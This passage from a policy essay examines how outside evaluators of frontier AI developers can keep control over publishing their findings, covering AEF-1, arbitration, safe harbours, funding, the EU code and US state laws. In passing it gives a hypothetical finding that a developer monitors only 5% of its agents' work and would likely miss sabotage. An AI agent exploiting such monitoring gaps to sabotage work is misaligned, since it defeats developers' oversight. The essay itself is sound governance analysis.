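Without making any threat, a developer that dislikes a report can turn the evaluator away next time, choose a different one or withdraw its funding. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may believe its future work or access depends on favourable findings, even if its current fee doesn't. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

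Developers' choice of evaluator can distort the public record even if nobody edits a report. Suppose three evaluators would criticise the same set of developers in 50%, 30% and 10% of their reports. About 30% of published reports would be critical if developers picked evaluators at random, but only 10% would be if every developer picked the most lenient one. Confidential contracts prevent outsiders from seeing that a stricter evaluator offered to do the job.

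Developers can also supply the resources an evaluator needs to keep working. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects. In one, the research community Masakhane translated two benchmarks into six African languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Masakhane controlled the design and published independently, but they rated the project only partly independent because it relied on free credits from OpenAI and the companies could have ended its access. They count a grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they don't count a developer's credits.

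### Publishing the terms

One remedy is for evaluators to tell readers what terms they worked under. The main standard for this is AEF-1, which includes a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025. The non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

Brundage and colleagues list the standard's subjects as evaluator identity, scope, access limits and publication constraints. Its main conditions are:

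- **Identity:** The developer must not control the evaluator through its organisation or its money, and payment must not depend on the results. The evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest, such as equity or financial dependence.
- **Scope:** The evaluator chooses what to examine and how, and doesn't just validate methods the developer has selected.
- **Access:** The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internals. It also has enough computing power and time to explore and repeat its tests.
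- **Publication:** The evaluator decides how to present its results.

The forum lists three early adopters: Transluce for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR for its Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio for its working principles. All three are evaluators, and a developer that hasn't accepted AEF-1 can still offer them worse terms.

AEF-1 makes contracts easier to compare, but it doesn't fully settle who controls publication. METR completed the AEF-1 checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, although the four companies in that pilot could redact their own information and leave silently, so an evaluator can apparently adopt the standard and still accept both terms. Readers see a completed checklist only if the report is published, so they learn nothing about the terms of an evaluation that a developer blocked. A public register that listed evaluations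 when they began would help more in those cases.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the standard is full of loopholes. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff also work for the developer, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, although the checklist didn't require it to. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist didn't mention it. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

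AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the assessor, but doesn't expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named the interpretability company Goodfire as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't necessarily disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company.

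The forum could close most of these gaps by adding a few more questions. Bak-Coleman's objection that AEF-1 can't address future access would be harder to resolve, because an evaluator can disclose that it hopes to work with a developer again and still soften its criticism because of that hope.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum in September, goes further than the standard. Its signatories include Joy Buolamwini and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Under its conditions, evaluators who work inside a developer should keep full editorial control, be free to describe their access and terms, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The developer could redact findings and evidence only through a time-limited process and for a few reasons, such as critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information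 and public safety.

These conditions would give the evaluator control over its conclusions. But the time limit applies only to the redaction process, so a redaction made in time could apparently be permanent. The signatories also don't explain who decides whether an interest is "critical". Anthropic could have argued that its redactions to METR's November assessment met that test, and METR might have agreed about some of them.

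The signatories also want each developer to give several evaluators access and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This is a good way to deal with lenient evaluators, because if all three in the earlier example examined the same company, readers could see that one was much less critical than the others.

### A procedure for disputes

Brundage and colleagues propose a procedure for the stage between the draft and the final report. The developer can correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor may have missed and respond to preliminary conclusions at fixed points. The auditor records these responses and, where appropriate, includes them in the final record with an explanation of how it dealt with them. If the two sides still disagree, they go to arbitration or a similar process that doesn't significantly delay the audit.

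Different readers would then get different versions:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The developer's board and relevant executives | The full report |
| Regulators | The full report in some cases, otherwise a lightly redacted version |
| Other employees | A lightly redacted version |
| The public | A standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions |

The company could publish the public summary itself, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Disputes about redactions would go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

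Arbitration would replace a developer's veto with an outsider's decision. Suppose an evaluator writes that a developer reviews only 5% of its agents' work and would probably miss sabotage. The developer wants to remove both statements because attackers could use them. An arbitrator might let the developer remove the figure but not the conclusion. Under OpenAI's published supplier terms, OpenAI could have refused to approve either statement.

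The proposal doesn't specify who appoints the arbitrator or what happens before the arbitrator rules. If nothing can be published until then, the developer gains from every day of delay. A contract could instead allow ten days for a ruling, after which the evaluator publishes with the disputed passage blacked out and marked as disputed. The developer would keep its secret, and readers would know that the two sides disagreed.

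The auditor's statement about the summary is a useful but fairly weak check. If the company writes a misleading summary, the auditor can refuse to endorse it, but readers will notice the missing endorsement only if they expect one. The company might also publish no summary at all. The statement should also cover anything else the company writes about the audit in the same document. A statement with that scope would have covered Anthropic's summary at the front of the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, which left out METR's caution.

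Under the proposal, auditors would also list what they couldn't examine and why, including any refusal of access. Even if the developer removed the most sensitive findings, readers could then see, for example, that an auditor had reviewed the models but not the company's security. This would help them avoid one of the abstraction errors Brundage and colleagues warn about.

The paper recommends an "auditor of auditors" to enforce standards, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. It could accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine them. This would deter auditors from going easy on their clients, but the body would also need power over developers to stop them blocking reports.

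Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower kind of report, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the results. This might lead to fewer disputes. For example, if a developer has announced that it monitors all its internal agents, it can hardly argue that the subject is confidential when an evaluator finds that it doesn't. But the developer still decides which claims to make, and it could respond by making vaguer ones.

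### Safe harbours and promises not to retaliate

Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour for good-faith safety research and auditing. It would protect researchers from lawsuits and from technical penalties, such as account closure, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practices and did not misuse sensitive information. If a dispute arose, someone would check afterwards whether they had met these conditions.

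Developers' ordinary terms of service show why researchers want this. Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to get past them, and the four developers below all restricted that in terms they published by 2025:

| Developer | Rule on getting past safeguards | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers may not bypass its safety mitigations | None in the same clause |
| Anthropic | Customers may not jailbreak its models to produce harmful outputs | With Anthropic's prior authorisation |
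| Google | Customers may not circumvent its safety filters | Google may allow some scientific or educational uses |
| xAI | Customers may not circumvent its safeguards | Official testers and others with xAI's approval |

These rules make sense for ordinary customers, since a developer can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts. But the exceptions depend on the developer's permission or judgement. A researcher who wants to publish something embarrassing would be safer with a written promise that applies to anyone who meets the conditions.

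Developers can make that promise without waiting for a law. They could state on their websites what testing they permit, where to report problems, and that they won't retaliate.

A law could also protect professional auditors from some lawsuits. Auditors usually have much less money than developers, so even a small chance of a huge claim could lead them to refuse to audit the riskiest systems. But Brundage and colleagues worry that too much protection could leave someone harmed by a model with no one to sue, if the developer could also blame the audit.

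Safe harbours work best for public models. If a developer closes a researcher's account a day after a critical report, the connection is fairly clear. But a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator to test its next pre-release model can say that its staff were busy or that another team had more relevant skills, and retaliation would be hard to prove. A general safe harbour also probably wouldn't override an approval clause in the evaluator's own contract.

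For evaluators who work inside a company, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreements that cover access, security, independence and legal protection. Its suggested security measures include company-managed devices and activity logs, but it also warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. An evaluator who drafts a report on a company-managed laptop may be giving the developer an early look at the criticism. The agreement should therefore state who can read the notes and who keeps them after the evaluator leaves.

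### Pooled funding

Pooled funding would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by withdrawing money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to handle funding and accreditation, because developers currently select the vendors who assess them.

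If the developers' own industry body chose which evaluators to pay, developers could still collectively favour lenient ones, which would make the funding less independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems, which seems right. Developers could supply the money while someone else chose the evaluators.

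A fund wouldn't settle who controls publication, though. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI still had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it needed OpenAI's information. Pooled funding would help for-profit auditors most, and it would have to come with access and a right to publish.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has some of the clearest rules on publication. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test them before release. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early for an evaluator and can't find a qualified one.

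Signatories also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model after its release. This includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, if available, the model's written reasoning. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test the model and publish what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must meet several conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data.

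Evaluators must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, but that procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. The code allows longer delays only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

A limit of thirty business days, or about six weeks, settles who controls publication in most cases, because the evaluator can eventually publish without the developer's consent. If an evaluator had reported a flaw in Claude Opus 5.5 on its launch day, 22 September, the limit would have expired on about 3 November, six days before Claude Mythos 5.2 came out. A six-week wait is much more useful than a 90-day one, but it is still too long for a finding that needs no repair.

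The exception is the weakest part, because a developer could claim that almost any report on how to get a model to help with weapons would increase the risk. It would be safer for someone other than the developer to decide whether the exception applies.

The rules are also weaker for tests before release. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model and include any available reports from outside evaluators. They do this in a way that leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings and respects existing duties of confidentiality. An approval clause like OpenAI's creates such a duty, so the regulator may see a report that the public can't, or see only part of it.

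Much of the code is about informing the regulator rather than the public. For example, its separate rules on model documentation require developers to give the AI Office the latest version on request but only recommend publishing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. At least one large developer, Meta, declined to sign the code in 2025.

The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Future of Life Institute (2026) commented in April on draft rules that would specify what access this involves, including to the model's weights, the computers it runs on and anything the developer's own employees can use. A developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by refusing the next request, as it can with a private evaluator. But the experts would be working for the Commission, so it would have more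 say than they would over what became public. The Commission has also held a workshop on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it, though they could apparently comply by reporting that none did.

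Developers can redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is a good rule, but it doesn't apply to an evaluator's report. The evaluator's right to publish, if it has one, still comes from its contract.

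SB 53 could indirectly help an evaluator whose report is never published. It bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If a developer blocked a damaging report and then announced that outsiders had found no problems, the state's attorney general could sue the developer. But the attorney general would first have to learn that the report existed, and the law's whistleblower protections cover employees, not outside evaluators.

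New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on developers publishing their own safety frameworks and doesn't settle who controls an outsider's report.

Both states may go further. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. A mandatory audit would stop a developer from going without an evaluator, but the developer might still be able to choose a lenient one or keep the report private,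 so a good law would need to deal with those options too.

### What government institutes publish

Government institutes, like private evaluators, depend on voluntary access, which can limit their freedom to decide what to publish even though developers don't fund them. In a 2024 account of its approach, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that it would publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

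This leaves the decision with the institute, but a developer can presumably influence it by marking information as proprietary. The public also can't tell whether the institute left out a result because it was dangerous, because the developer objected, or because it wasn't very interesting. The institute did publish its reports on Mythos 5's attack, which shows that it will release findings that embarrass a developer and itself.

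Canada's institute has argued for a more open approach, which the UK AI Security Institute summarised as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold details such as hazardous biological data or ways to get round safeguards. ISED, the department behind the Canadian post, also wants evaluators to state which risks and kinds of users a test covers, so that readers know how far the results apply. These rules are sensible for dangerous information, but they don't settle what an institute should do when a developer simply wants to keep a finding private.

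The US institute's publications have differed depending on how it got access to the models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release and give the companies feedback on safety. Later that year it published joint reports with the UK institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it published a very critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could download without asking. It might have been just as critical of an American model with the same problems, but it could have risked losing access to that developer's models before release.

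When several institutes work together, the ones that run the tests also have the most control over the results. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by an international network of institutes, including one for which Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and led that part of the analysis. Kenyan staff became co-authors of the report, but there is no record that they could have repeated the tests and published a separate report.

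### The White House accord and Amodei's proposals

In September 2026, several leading developers promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research welcomed this but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked resources or developers ignored their findings. The same month, six companies signed the White House accord with President Trump.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary.

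These deadlines don't settle who controls publication. A company could meet them by hiring an auditor that reports only to the board. Companies also choose their own auditors and will probably sign contracts before the minimum standards exist. If those contracts contain an approval right, the January standards may not change it, since they cover the companies' controls and not their auditors' rights. The simplest improvement would be for each company to publish the relevant clauses when it names its auditor, as OpenAI did with its testing agreements in 2025.

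In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading developers. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

If Congress passed such a law, a developer could no longer avoid outside testing altogether. That would remove much of the pressure on evaluators to accept bad terms, as long as the developer couldn't pick whichever evaluator offered it a veto. The law would also have to give evaluators the right to publish, because compulsory access doesn't include that right.

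The waiting period could make the right to publish more useful. Twenty business days of testing, a week of writing and a week for the developer's response take 42 days. Even with a 60-day wait, the evaluator could publish more than two weeks before the developer started using the model to build its successor. Without the right to publish, only the developer and perhaps the government would know what the evaluator had found.
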